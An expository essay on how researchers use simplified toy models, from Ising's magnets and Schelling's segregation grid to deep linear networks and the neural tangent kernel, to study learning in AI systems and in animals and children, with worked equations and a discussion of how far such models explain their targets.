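# Constrained models and learning models as ways to study AI and cognition

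## What constrained models are and why researchers use them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on parameters, which are numbers set by an automatic procedure called training rather than chosen by people. Training adjusts the parameters until the program predicts a large body of example text well, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Inspecting its parameters at one per second would take about 50,000 years. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

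The training text is as hard to survey as the parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another language model, whose training started on a mixture of 19 datasets and widened to 57, with the proportions changing throughout a run of 12.5 trillion tokens. If such a model answers a question oddly, nobody can simply look up the passage or parameter responsible.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a developer can record every parameter and every intermediate result at every step of training. But so many of these quantities interact that the researchers see almost no hope for a theory that follows each one. Human minds are harder to study in one respect, because a psychologist can observe a person's choices but not the quantities behind them.

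Researchers therefore often study a **constrained model**, a smaller model whose parts, inputs and rules they keep few and fixed so that someone can analyse it fully. It is usually called a toy model, which *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) defines as a simplified version of a complex system that keeps only what a specific theoretical question requires. A **learning model** is a flexible model whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data and can change during training. The **target system** is the real system that the researcher wants to understand, such as a large language model or a human learner. **Transfer** means that a conclusion reached in one model also holds in another model or in the target system, and researchers need it to learn about the target from a constrained model.

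### The Ising model

Physicists have long used constrained models, and the best-known case concerns magnets. A piece of iron can stay magnetised after the external magnetic field is removed. Heating weakens this magnetisation, which vanishes at the Curie temperature. In 1922 the Hamburg physicist Wilhelm Lenz had his doctoral student Ernst Ising investigate whether a model made of tiny interacting magnets would behave this way. *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (Folk, 2022) reconstructs what Ising did.

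Ising left out nearly everything about iron. He kept a row of elementary magnets, each pointing in one of two opposite directions. Two neighbours that point opposite ways cost an amount of energy ε, magnets further apart have no effect on each other, and heat disturbs the order at random. For this row he could calculate the magnetisation exactly. Per magnet, it is

$$M = \frac{\sinh \alpha}{\sqrt{\sinh^2 \alpha + e^{-2\beta}}}$$

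where α is the strength of the outside field relative to the heat, and β is the energy ε relative to the heat. When the field is off, α is zero and so is sinh α. The top of the fraction is then zero, while the bottom stays positive at any temperature above absolute zero. So M is zero, and the row does not stay magnetised.

Ising then tried a double row, a row in which magnets also affect their next-but-one neighbours, and magnets with more than two possible directions. None of these stayed magnetised either, and he ended his thesis by supposing that a three-dimensional block wouldn't. When Lenz assessed the thesis, he took the result as a reason to ask whether magnetised iron is in thermal equilibrium.

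Ising's calculation was right, but his supposition was wrong. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls showed that a flat sheet of the same magnets does stay magnetised at low temperatures, and the same is true of a block. Counting mismatched neighbours explains the difference. In a long row, reversing a stretch of 10,000 magnets creates two mismatched pairs, one at each end, the same number as reversing a single magnet. This takes energy 2ε however long the stretch, so heat breaks up the alignment of any sufficiently long row. In a sheet, reversing a square patch of 10,000 magnets creates 400 mismatched pairs along its edge, and a bigger patch takes more energy. At low temperatures large reversed patches are so rare that most of the magnets keep pointing the same way. Ising had studied a row because he could solve that case, but whether the magnets stay magnetised depends on the number of dimensions.

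Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly in 1944, for the case without an external magnetic field. The three-dimensional model still had no exact solution as of January 2026, according to *100 Glorious Years of the Ising Model* (2026), but simulations and other numerical methods give accurate values for its behaviour near the phase transition.

In two or three dimensions, the Ising model does much better than its crudeness suggests. It loses its magnetisation at a definite temperature, as iron does, and it even gives usable numbers for some materials. *Emergence* (2025), a review of how large-scale behaviour arises from many small parts, attributes such successes to universality, which means that systems with very different microscopic details follow the same laws near such a transition. Most of the details Ising left out therefore make no difference there.

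### Neural networks, training and language models

Ising wrote down his model's rule and worked out its consequences, and nothing in the model learns. In machine learning, the researcher leaves part of the rule to training, which is easiest to see in a very small model. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks of a few units to predict the choices of animals and people. In one task, two monkeys chose repeatedly between two actions. One action was rewarded more often, and the odds occasionally switched without warning.

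A **neural network** is a calculation made up of many simple units. In the plainest design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The network that best predicted the monkeys' actions had two units of a somewhat more elaborate design. For each trial, it took in the monkey's previous action, where that action had led and whether a reward followed, and it output a probability for each possible next action. The units also received their own previous values, so two numbers carried a summary of the past from trial to trial. These numbers, called state variables, change at every trial, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

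Training needs a score to improve. The **loss** is a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For choices and for words, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If the network gave a probability of 0.8 to the action that the monkey then took, the loss for that trial is 0.22. If it gave that action only 0.2, the loss is 1.61. In its simplest form, training starts from random parameter values and repeats one small correction many times:

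$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, and ∇L is how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. The small number η sets the step size. Each step shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network can also lower its loss by memorising chance patterns in its training data. Researchers therefore judge it on **held-out data**, examples not used in training. Li and colleagues split the trials into ten consecutive blocks. They trained and tuned the network on nine blocks, measured its loss on the remaining one, and then repeated this with a different block held out.

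A **language model** is trained by the same procedure, with text in place of choices. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the actual next token. Large language models are mostly **transformers**, networks in which the calculation for each token uses the tokens before it, with the text itself determining how much each earlier token counts. This long first stage is followed by **fine-tuning**, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned separate versions of its model for mathematics, coding and other fields, and trained them further by rewarding good answers. It then trained a single model to reproduce the behavior of these specialized versions.

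### How much the researcher fixes in advance

The two-unit network is a learning model, because training produced its behaviour, and also a constrained model, because someone can plot everything it does. A model can be both, and models differ in how much the researcher decides beforehand.

Ising fixed everything in his model except the temperature and the field. A psychologist who writes a classical model of choice fixes the rule by which a reward makes an action more attractive, and leaves a few parameters open, such as how quickly old rewards lose their influence. The classical models that Li and colleagues used for comparison had roughly 2 to 10 parameters. Their own networks of one or two units had 40 to 80. The researchers fixed the number and type of units, and the networks learned the rule through training. DeepSeek's engineers fixed the layout of the network, the text, the loss and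 the method of correction, which left 1.6 trillion parameters to be set by training.

The data can be constrained too, separately from the network. Ziming Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), makes this the main difference between toy models in physics and in AI. A physicist has to take the behaviour of iron as it comes, whereas an AI researcher can design the data as freely as the network. Liu writes this as "Model = Network + Data" and gets four combinations:

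| | Simple data | Complex data |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple network** | Much of machine-learning theory; for example, a study of how a small network comes to draw on only a few of the tokens before it | Traditional science; for example, a test of whether a dataset has a particular symmetry |
| **Complex network** | Zeyuan Zhu's *Physics of LLMs* project, which gives full-scale language-model designs carefully controlled tasks | Mainstream AI, such as DeepSeek-V4 |

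In the symmetry test, a researcher builds a network that can represent only patterns with a particular symmetry, such as patterns that look the same after a rotation. If the network fits the data well, the data probably have that symmetry, and if it fits badly, they probably do not. The restriction makes the result informative, because a network that could fit anything would fit the data whether or not they had the symmetry. The two-unit network belongs in the same cell of the table, since it is also a constrained network applied to real data, in this case the choices of monkeys.

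Liu calls any model a "toy model" unless both the network and its data are complex. This is a broad use of the term, since it includes large transformers applied to artificial tasks, which are still far too big for anyone to analyse in full. But an artificial task gives researchers control. Every example follows a known rule, so they can trace an error to a particular part of that rule.

### What simplification buys and what it can cost

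Researchers constrain models to make them easier to analyse and control. If a model has few enough parts, a researcher can sometimes derive its behaviour exactly, as Ising did, or change one ingredient and see precisely what follows. Albantakis places toy models between realistic simulations, which can become as hard to understand as the thing they imitate, and thought experiments, which usually have no working parts. Constrained models also need less data. Li and colleagues found that their small networks, trained on one animal at a time, needed 500 to 3,000 trials to predict better than the classical models.

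Flexible models capture more of the real behaviour. Given enough trials, the small networks predicted the animals' choices better than every one of more than 30 classical models, including models of an ideal reasoner with full knowledge of the task. The handwritten rules are clear, but they don't quite describe what the animals did. Whether clarity or accuracy matters more depends on the kind of explanation the researcher wants.

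The danger of a constrained model is that its conclusions may not transfer to the real system, because the simplification removed something that mattered. Ising's row is one example. Another comes from machine learning, where theorists can solve the training of a network exactly if they treat its output as a linear function of its parameters. Simon and colleagues describe how much this approach explains and where it fails. They note that ordinary networks develop new internal features of the data as they train and the simplified ones do not, so theorists who rely on the simplified ones often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

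Agreement between the two systems can mislead as well. Liu reports the common criticism that a toy model's result may appear in the real model for entirely different reasons. The **mechanism**, the parts and steps that together produce the behaviour, would then differ even though the behaviour matched. A researcher who relied on the toy model's mechanism would go wrong as soon as conditions changed.

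In *Exploring Minds*, Greif (2019) borrows the term "neutral analogy" from the philosopher Mary Hesse. It means a likeness between model and target that the researcher assumes but cannot yet confirm or rule out. Hesse valued such analogies because they generate predictions to test. Researchers go wrong when they treat one as established, as Ising did when he extended his result from a one-dimensional row to a three-dimensional block.

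For magnets, universality explains which details physicists can safely leave out of a model. Simon and colleagues think a similar explanation is emerging for neural networks, citing regularities that recur across very different models and tasks. But they acknowledge that the toy models closest to real networks each capture only part of how learning works, and that no common framework connects them. Until one does, researchers have to check case by case whether a toy model's results carry over to real networks. Liu advises doing this gradually, changing one feature of the toy model at a time to make it more like the real one.

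## Choosing what the model is meant to show

A constrained model needs to match its target only as closely as the researcher's aim requires. Showing that a mechanism could produce a behaviour takes less evidence than showing that it does, and a researcher who only wants to predict the behaviour may not need to know the mechanism. Choosing the aim comes before building the model, because the aim determines what the researcher can leave out and what evidence to collect.

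### Three aims and the evidence each one needs

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of how cities become racially segregated. He scattered two kinds of agents over a grid and left some squares empty. In the usual version, an agent is content if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, which means three out of eight when all the surrounding squares are full. An agent that isn't content moves to an empty square where it would be. Each move changes the mix for the agent's old and new neighbours, and some of them then move too. After a few rounds the grid has separated into blocks of a single kind, even though every agent would have been content in a local minority.

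Schelling's model gives a **how-possibly explanation**, which describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour without showing that it does so in the target. Such explanations are most useful against claims of necessity. Schelling's model challenges the claim that segregation must come from strong racial hostility, because segregation arises in the model without such hostility. For this, Schelling needed only a credible scenario and rules that produce segregation, not data from a real city. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, explain that a scenario is credible if it is coherent and people who know the field find it plausible.

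A **how-actually explanation** identifies the mechanism that actually produces the behaviour in the target, so the evidence has to come from the target. To explain Chicago's segregation this way using Schelling's model, researchers would have to show that residents have the mild preferences in the model and that the city would be less segregated without those preferences. Research on American cities mostly suggests otherwise. Many residents want their own group to be the majority where they live, and housing discrimination can separate groups regardless of their preferences.

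A model meant for prediction is judged by how well it does on held-out data, and its parts need not correspond to anything in the target. Suzuki and Sugawara give the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets accurately while placing the Earth at the centre. Likewise, the success of Li and colleagues' two-unit network does not by itself show that a monkey's brain keeps track of the same two numbers.

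### Embedded and autonomous toy models

A how-actually explanation is supposed to rest on premises that are true or nearly true. Every toy model contains idealisations, which are assumptions that leave out or distort something in the target, so it is not obvious how a toy model could explain what actually happens. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that a toy model's ability to do this depends largely on whether it is based on a well-tested theory.

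Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model **embedded** if it is built within a theory such as Newtonian mechanics. Their example is a model of the solar system that contains only the Sun and one planet. Newton's laws imply that the planet moves in an ellipse. The model leaves out the pull of the other planets, but an astronomer can use the same laws to calculate how strong that pull is and how it changes the orbit. The model meets the two conditions that Reutlinger and colleagues set for how-actually understanding from an embedded model. The theory must allow the researcher to interpret and justify the idealisations, and the explanation's premises must be at least approximately true on that interpretation.

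They also count the Ising model as embedded in quantum mechanics. Ising's mistake shows why they need the conditions. His one-dimensional row belongs to the same theory as the three-dimensional block, but nothing in the theory justifies treating a block of iron as a row.

A toy model is **autonomous** if it is not a model of any well-tested theory. Schelling's is one. Another is a model of incomes that Drăgulescu and Yakovenko published in 2000, which treats trade like collisions between gas molecules. Two randomly chosen agents pool all their money, $m_i$ and $m_j$, and split it at random:

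$$m_i' = \varepsilon\,(m_i + m_j), \qquad m_j' = (1-\varepsilon)(m_i + m_j)$$

Here ε is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each trade. If the agents hold 30 and 70 and ε is 0.2, they leave with 20 and 80. The agents have no preferences or plans, and the total amount of money never changes. Even so, the model reproduces the general shape of the income distribution in many real economies.

Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways of arguing that such a model nevertheless explains what actually happens:

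- A researcher could put the missing details back, as the astronomer does. But without a theory, there is nothing to guide this except trial and error against data.
- A researcher could argue that the omitted details make no difference. This works for some idealisations about gases, but nobody has shown that income and education are irrelevant to segregation. In the money model the details do matter. A later version, in which agents save part of their money instead of pooling it all, fits the income data better.
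- A researcher could say that the model describes a tendency that operates when nothing interferes. Physicists can say this about gravity because they also know how to combine it with air resistance. No comparable law describes how mild preferences combine with discrimination.

They conclude that some autonomous toy models, including these two, give only how-possibly understanding, but they don't claim this of all such models. They think this understanding still has value because it can correct false beliefs about what is necessary, suggest better models (as the money model did) and help students grasp an idea quickly.

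Adding realism also has a drawback, because a detailed model can be hard to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, using demographic data on real residents. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp such a model well enough to understand unemployment through it.

Most toy models in AI look autonomous, because neural networks have no well-tested general theory. But AI researchers, unlike Schelling, know the exact rules their target follows, even if they cannot work out its behaviour from them. The MIT bag model in particle physics, which Reutlinger and colleagues also discuss, is a closer parallel than Schelling's model. Physicists have a theory of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, but at low energies they can solve its equations only with large computer simulations. In the bag model, quarks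 move freely inside a hard sphere. The model keeps one central feature of the theory, that quarks cannot escape, but it is not itself a model of the theory. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding such a model gives.

An AI researcher with a toy model should therefore claim only a how-possibly explanation until there is evidence from the system being modelled. That evidence is often easier to get in AI than in social science. A researcher can change one component of a language model and see whether its behaviour changes too, but cannot rerun the history of Chicago with residents who have different preferences.

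### Whether a toy model describes its target

Some philosophers reject the starting point of this analysis. Luczak argued in 2017 that some toy models do not represent a target, so it makes no sense to ask how accurately they represent one. *Probing Possibilities* takes a related view of models whose rules researchers stipulate. These models also help researchers learn what could exist, so their value does not depend mainly on matching a particular system.

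Nguyen, by contrast, argued in 2020 that toy models can describe their targets accurately if people read them properly. On this reading, Schelling's model implies that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour is susceptible to segregation, not that the people of Chicago follow a 30% rule. Chicago can have this susceptibility even if other forces are stronger there. Nguyen therefore thinks the model plausibly gives a how-actually explanation.

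The last step does not follow. A smoker is susceptible to lung cancer, but a particular smoker's cancer may have come from asbestos. Similarly, Schelling may be right about what mild preferences can do even if the segregation in Chicago has other causes. So a toy model can describe something true about its target and still explain only how the behaviour is possible. To explain why the behaviour actually occurs, the researcher has to show that it depends on the mechanism, for instance by finding that the behaviour weakens when the mechanism is absent.

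### Generality, realism and precision

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins described what modellers have to give up. Genes, ages, competing species and a changing environment all affect one another, so a complete model of an animal population might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the time could not solve the equations, and even if they could, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything to a biologist.

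Biologists have to simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision in the same model. He described three strategies. Many fishery biologists gave up generality: they measured the few quantities that mattered to one species over a short time and made exact predictions for that case. Physicists who moved into biology usually gave up realism. They wrote general equations with exact solutions, ignored factors such as time lags, and hoped the errors would be small or cancel out. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and concluded, for example, that one kind of environment favours more specialised species than another.

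The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that nothing makes these aims conflict. They gave each a formal definition, which Rice (2025) quotes in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*. A model is more general if it applies to more real systems and more realistic if it takes account of more variables known to have an effect. It is precise if it gives exact numerical predictions. They then compared two equations for the growth of a population of size N:

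$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = rN + \alpha N^2$$

The number r is the growth rate, and α is the effect of crowding. When α is zero, the longer equation turns into the shorter one. The longer equation therefore covers every case the shorter one does and more, includes an additional factor, and still gives exact numbers once someone has measured r and α, so it is no worse on any of the three definitions.

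In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins agreed that a modeller can sometimes improve generality, realism and precision at once, but claimed that nobody can maximise all three. A poor model can be improved in every respect, but as models get better, gains in one respect increasingly come at the expense of another. He argued that if adding terms always helped, modellers would have no reason to stop.

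He also denied that the longer equation is more general in any sense that matters to a biologist. A biologist who includes crowding has to look for it, measure it and perhaps control it in an experiment. Even a tiny negative α makes the population level off instead of growing without limit. Extra detail can also make a model less realistic. A modeller can reasonably write that plants need "nutrients", but replacing that word with "zinc and magnesium" implies that nitrogen does not matter.

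Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, defends Levins by arguing that his claim was about the practice of building models as well as their formal properties. This seems the best way to settle the dispute. Orzack and Sober showed that logic alone does not always force a choice, but a researcher with limited time, data and ability to follow the mathematics still has to make one. Some conflicts are formal, however. Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The structure of tradeoffs in model building*, found several between the precision of a model's parameters and two kinds of generality.

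Rice adds a practical conflict that the earlier debate had neglected. Researchers want models that they can build from and test against the experiments available to them, but they also want models they can use in many settings. Ecologists, for example, want to understand many species over large areas and over decades or centuries, but their experiments usually cover a few square metres and at most a dozen species, and ten years counts as a long study. Conversely, the concept of fitness applies to everything that evolves, but biologists can rarely measure it directly, so they count something else, such as fertilised eggs. Rice argues that progress on one aim usually makes the other harder to achieve, though modellers can sometimes advance both.

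### Robustness analysis

Since every model contains false assumptions, a result may come from one of them and not from anything in the target. Levins's remedy, **robustness analysis**, is to study the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if all the models give the same result, it probably does not depend on any one model's particular assumptions.

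Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example about predators and prey. In the simplest model, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Prey multiply at rate r, predators die at rate m, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. Both populations rise and fall for ever. Setting the two equations to zero gives their average sizes, r/a for the predators and m/(ab) for the prey. The ratio of predators to prey is therefore

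$$\rho = \frac{rb}{m}$$

Suppose a farmer sprays a pesticide that harms both the pest, which is the prey, and its predators. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so ρ falls and the prey become more common relative to the predators. If r drops from 1.0 to 0.8 and m rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the average number of prey goes up by 40% and the average number of predators goes down by 20%.

To check whether this depends on the model's crude assumptions, Weisberg adds a limit K on how many prey the environment can support. The endless cycles disappear, but the ratio becomes

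$$\rho = \frac{r(abK - m)}{aKm}$$

which still falls when r falls and m rises. The result also survives if each predator can eat only so much. The cycles of constant size were a product of the simplest model's assumptions, whereas the effect of the pesticide was not.

Weisberg's procedure starts with finding a result that the models share. The researcher then looks for the structure that produces it in every model, works out what that structure corresponds to in the real world, and finally tests what would break the connection. The outcome is a conditional statement that, other things being equal, if the structure is present, the result will follow.

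Orzack and Sober objected to robustness analysis too. If every model in a set is false, they argued, the fact that they all imply something is no evidence that it is true. Levins replied that each model combines a core C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, with a variable part V, which may be false. If C implies the result R when combined with each of several variable parts, then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } V_n) \;\Rightarrow\; R$$

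If the variable parts cover every possibility, C alone implies R. If they cover only a wide range, the researcher can be more confident that C implies R. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show that C is true of the target, and Levins agreed that only observation can settle that. Weisberg goes further and suggests that if a varied enough set of models shares a structure, the real system very likely has it too. This is doubtful, because the models may share the structure only because their builders all built it in.

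Levins came across this problem in his original essay. Two quite different models implied that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. But in both, a high growth rate also made a population crash faster when it outgrew what the environment could support. Nobody had meant to assume this, and it may not be true of real animals. Adding a simple term for outside predators to one model could reverse the result.

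The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose several models with different designs and training texts all learn a difficult rule of English grammar. Suzuki and Sugawara reasonably count such agreement as a sign that the result is not an accident of one design. But developers typically train these models on thousands of times more text than a child hears. If the rule can be learned only from that much text, all the models will learn it, and their agreement will not be evidence about children.

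The remedy is to vary the shared assumption. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, and children hear fewer than 100 million by about age 13. Some entries did about as well on tests of grammar and language understanding as models trained on trillions of words. However, many of the best entries trained on the same text hundreds or thousands of times, which children don't do.

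### Language models as evidence of what is possible

Linguists disagree about whether they can learn anything from language models. Some dismiss the models because they merely predict words and learn so differently from children. Others, such as Steven Piantadosi, think the models' success undermines much of traditional linguistic theory. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that both sides confuse how-possibly explanations, which describe a way language could be learned, with how-actually explanations, which describe how humans learn it. In their view, the skeptics dismiss how-possibly explanations for not being how-actually ones, while the other side mistakes a possible route to language for the one humans take.

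Their own proposal is to use language models as Schelling used his grid, to test claims about what is necessary. A famous example is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children hear too little language, and too imperfect a sample, to work out complex grammar without strong inborn biases specific to language. A model that learned the grammar from similar input without such biases would be a counterexample, even if it worked nothing like a human brain.

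A model that learns grammar from trillions of words shows that grammar can be learned from text, but the argument is about the much smaller amount of language that children hear. The results so far are also mixed. Ziv and colleagues reported in 2025 that many language models do badly on several difficult constructions and often learn patterns found in no known language more easily than natural ones. In the same year, Johnsen found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions could generally judge sentences in ways that reflect the sentences' grammatical structure.

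Suzuki and Sugawara adopt two requirements from Cao and Yamins (2024) for a how-actually explanation of human language. The model must take in the same kind of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour, including their errors. Its internal stages must also correspond to the brain's, about as closely as one person's brain corresponds to another's. Cao and Yamins hold that some neural networks trained to recognise objects meet both requirements as models of vision. These networks make errors similar to those of humans and other primates, and their early, middle and late layers best predict activity at successive stages of the brain's visual pathway.

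Language models do not yet meet either requirement. They underestimate how much people slow down at sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which readers at first misunderstand. The comparison with the brain is harder to judge. Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that transformers predict much of the brain activity of people processing sentences, but in 2024 Feghhi and colleagues traced much of that success to simple features such as sentence length and word position. Neuroscientists also have not agreed on the stages by which the brain processes language, so there is no standard yet for a successful match.

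## Solving a model of learning exactly

The parameters of a language model interact too much for anyone to work out its training on paper. But for a simple enough network, one equation determines the whole course of learning, and researchers can solve it exactly, as Ising did for his row of magnets.

The best-known example is the **deep linear network**, a neural network with several layers but without the fixed curve in each unit. Its only parameters are weights, the numbers that multiply a unit's inputs. However many layers it has, it can compute only what a single layer could, because multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, accept that such a network will do badly on complex real problems. They chose it because it still learns in a nonlinear way, with the long plateaus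 and sudden improvements that ordinary networks show.

### A network with two weights

The smallest deep linear network has one unit in each layer. It multiplies the input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. Suppose the correct output is sx, where s is the strength of the association that the network has to learn. If the inputs are scaled so that x² averages 1, the loss is

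$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$$

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. When the steps are small, the weights change almost continuously:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

Time t is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. How fast each weight changes depends on the other weight. If b is close to zero, changing a hardly affects the output, so training hardly changes a.

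Only the product u = ab matters for the output. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = a\frac{db}{dt} + b\frac{da}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u)$$

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and a² + b² is then 2u. This gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u)$$

Orzack and Sober's equation for a crowded population has the same form, with a growth rate of 2s and a crowding effect of −2. The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches s. From a starting value u₀, it follows the S-shaped curve

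$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

and reaches half its final value at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)$$

When a network learns two separate associations, of strengths 3 and 1, with u starting at 0.001 for both, it has half learned the stronger one at about t = 1.33 and the weaker one at about t = 3.45. At t = 1.70 it has learned 90% of the stronger association and only 3% of the weaker. The loss therefore drops, stays nearly level for a while and drops again.

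A single-layer network, by contrast, has output wx, and its one weight obeys dw/dt = s − w. If w starts at zero, then w = s(1 − e^(−t)), which reaches half of s at about t = 0.69 whatever the value of s. The network is therefore halfway through learning both associations at the same time, and it learns fastest at the start. Both networks can compute the same functions and they train on the same data, so the stages come from the extra layer. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a later extension of this work, treats deep linear networks as a solvable model of what depth in particular does to learning.

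### From two weights to a whole network

A network with many inputs and outputs has a whole table of associations to learn, for instance between animals and their properties. Saxe and colleagues split this table with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition:

$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, \mathbf{u}_\alpha \mathbf{v}_\alpha^{T}$$

Here Σ is the table. Each term of the sum is a **mode**, a pattern that links a group of inputs (given by **v**) to a group of outputs (given by **u**) with strength s. Each mode follows its own copy of the two-weight equation, and the network learns the strong modes first.

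This reduction also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and that the starting weights already line up with the modes, so that the modes do not interfere. The second assumption is artificial, because lining up the weights requires knowing the modes before training. Saxe and colleagues therefore also simulated linear networks that started from small random weights. The formula still described the learning curves reasonably well, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat.

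They also restored the nonlinearity in the units and trained the network on the same 32 items, each with 1,000 properties. Its learning curves were again similar. But they warned that this agreement probably depends on the task, and they expected the formula to become inaccurate once the weights had grown enough for the nonlinearity to matter.

### Children's categories

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, used the model to explain how children learn categories. In one example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the properties than the one between birds and fish, so its mode is stronger and the network learns it earlier. Psychologists have long argued that infants and children also learn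 broad distinctions before fine ones, sometimes with abrupt changes after long periods of little progress.

The model also makes temporary errors like those of children, who sometimes believe things that nobody could have taught them, such as that worms have bones. The network predicts whether each item can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Only one of the four items, the canary, can fly, so once the network has learned what the items have in common, it predicts ¼ for each of them. Once it separates animals from plants, it predicts ½ for both animals. When it later separates birds from fish, the prediction rises to 1 for the canary and falls to 0 for the salmon. The prediction for the salmon therefore rises to ½ before it falls to 0, although the data don't change. A single-layer network never does this, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

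A third result is that the network generalises new facts more narrowly as training proceeds. Early on, its internal representations of all the items are similar, so if it learns that a pine has some new property, it extends the property to many other things. Later it extends the property only to close relatives of the pine. Children's generalisations also tend to narrow with age.

Saxe and colleagues even derive a threshold for learning a category at all. Suppose a category consists of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties, within a world of N_o items and N_f properties. A property occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The network can learn the category only if

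$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} > 1$$

When the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties has a value of 1.26, so it just passes. Simulated networks followed the predicted curve closely.

The researchers did not test the threshold on children. They compared the model with an earlier simulation that used nonlinear units and with published findings about children, and claimed only a qualitative match with each. They did not fit the equation to any child's learning or predict when a child would make a particular distinction. The model therefore gives a how-possibly explanation, showing that stages and false beliefs can arise without any special mechanism for reorganising concepts.

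An example from Saxe and colleagues shows why a stricter test would be hard. People usually name and recognise things most easily at a middle level, as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". With ordinary hierarchical data, the model favours the broadest level, but it favours the middle level if items from different middle-level categories differ enough. Because the model can fit either result, a real test would require measuring which items and properties children encounter.

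Stages in behaviour are also weak evidence about their cause. In *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025) point out that an animal might move through a series of strategies because it is deliberately testing hypotheses. But a network trained by small corrections can show the same progression without representing any strategy as such.

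### The neural tangent kernel

Another way to make learning solvable is to keep the curves and simplify how the output depends on the parameters. A deep linear network is linear in its input but not in its weights, since it multiplies weights together. The **neural tangent kernel** comes from the opposite simplification. It replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around its starting parameters θ₀:

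$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The output can still be a complicated function of x, but it now changes in proportion to the parameters. The kernel itself is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

It measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output for x. If the loss is half the average squared error over N examples with correct answers yᵢ, then

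$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

This equation holds for any network trained in small steps, but it is normally too hard to solve because the kernel changes as the parameters do. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stops changing in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The equation is then linear, and the error splits into components that each shrink as e^(−λt) with their own fixed rate λ.

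In the two-weight network, the kernel at x = x′ = 1 is a² + b², which is the factor multiplying (s − u) in the equation for u. As the network learns an association of strength 3, starting from 0.001, the kernel grows from 0.002 to 6. This growth makes the learning curve S-shaped. If the kernel were held constant, the curve would be a plain exponential, like that of a single layer.

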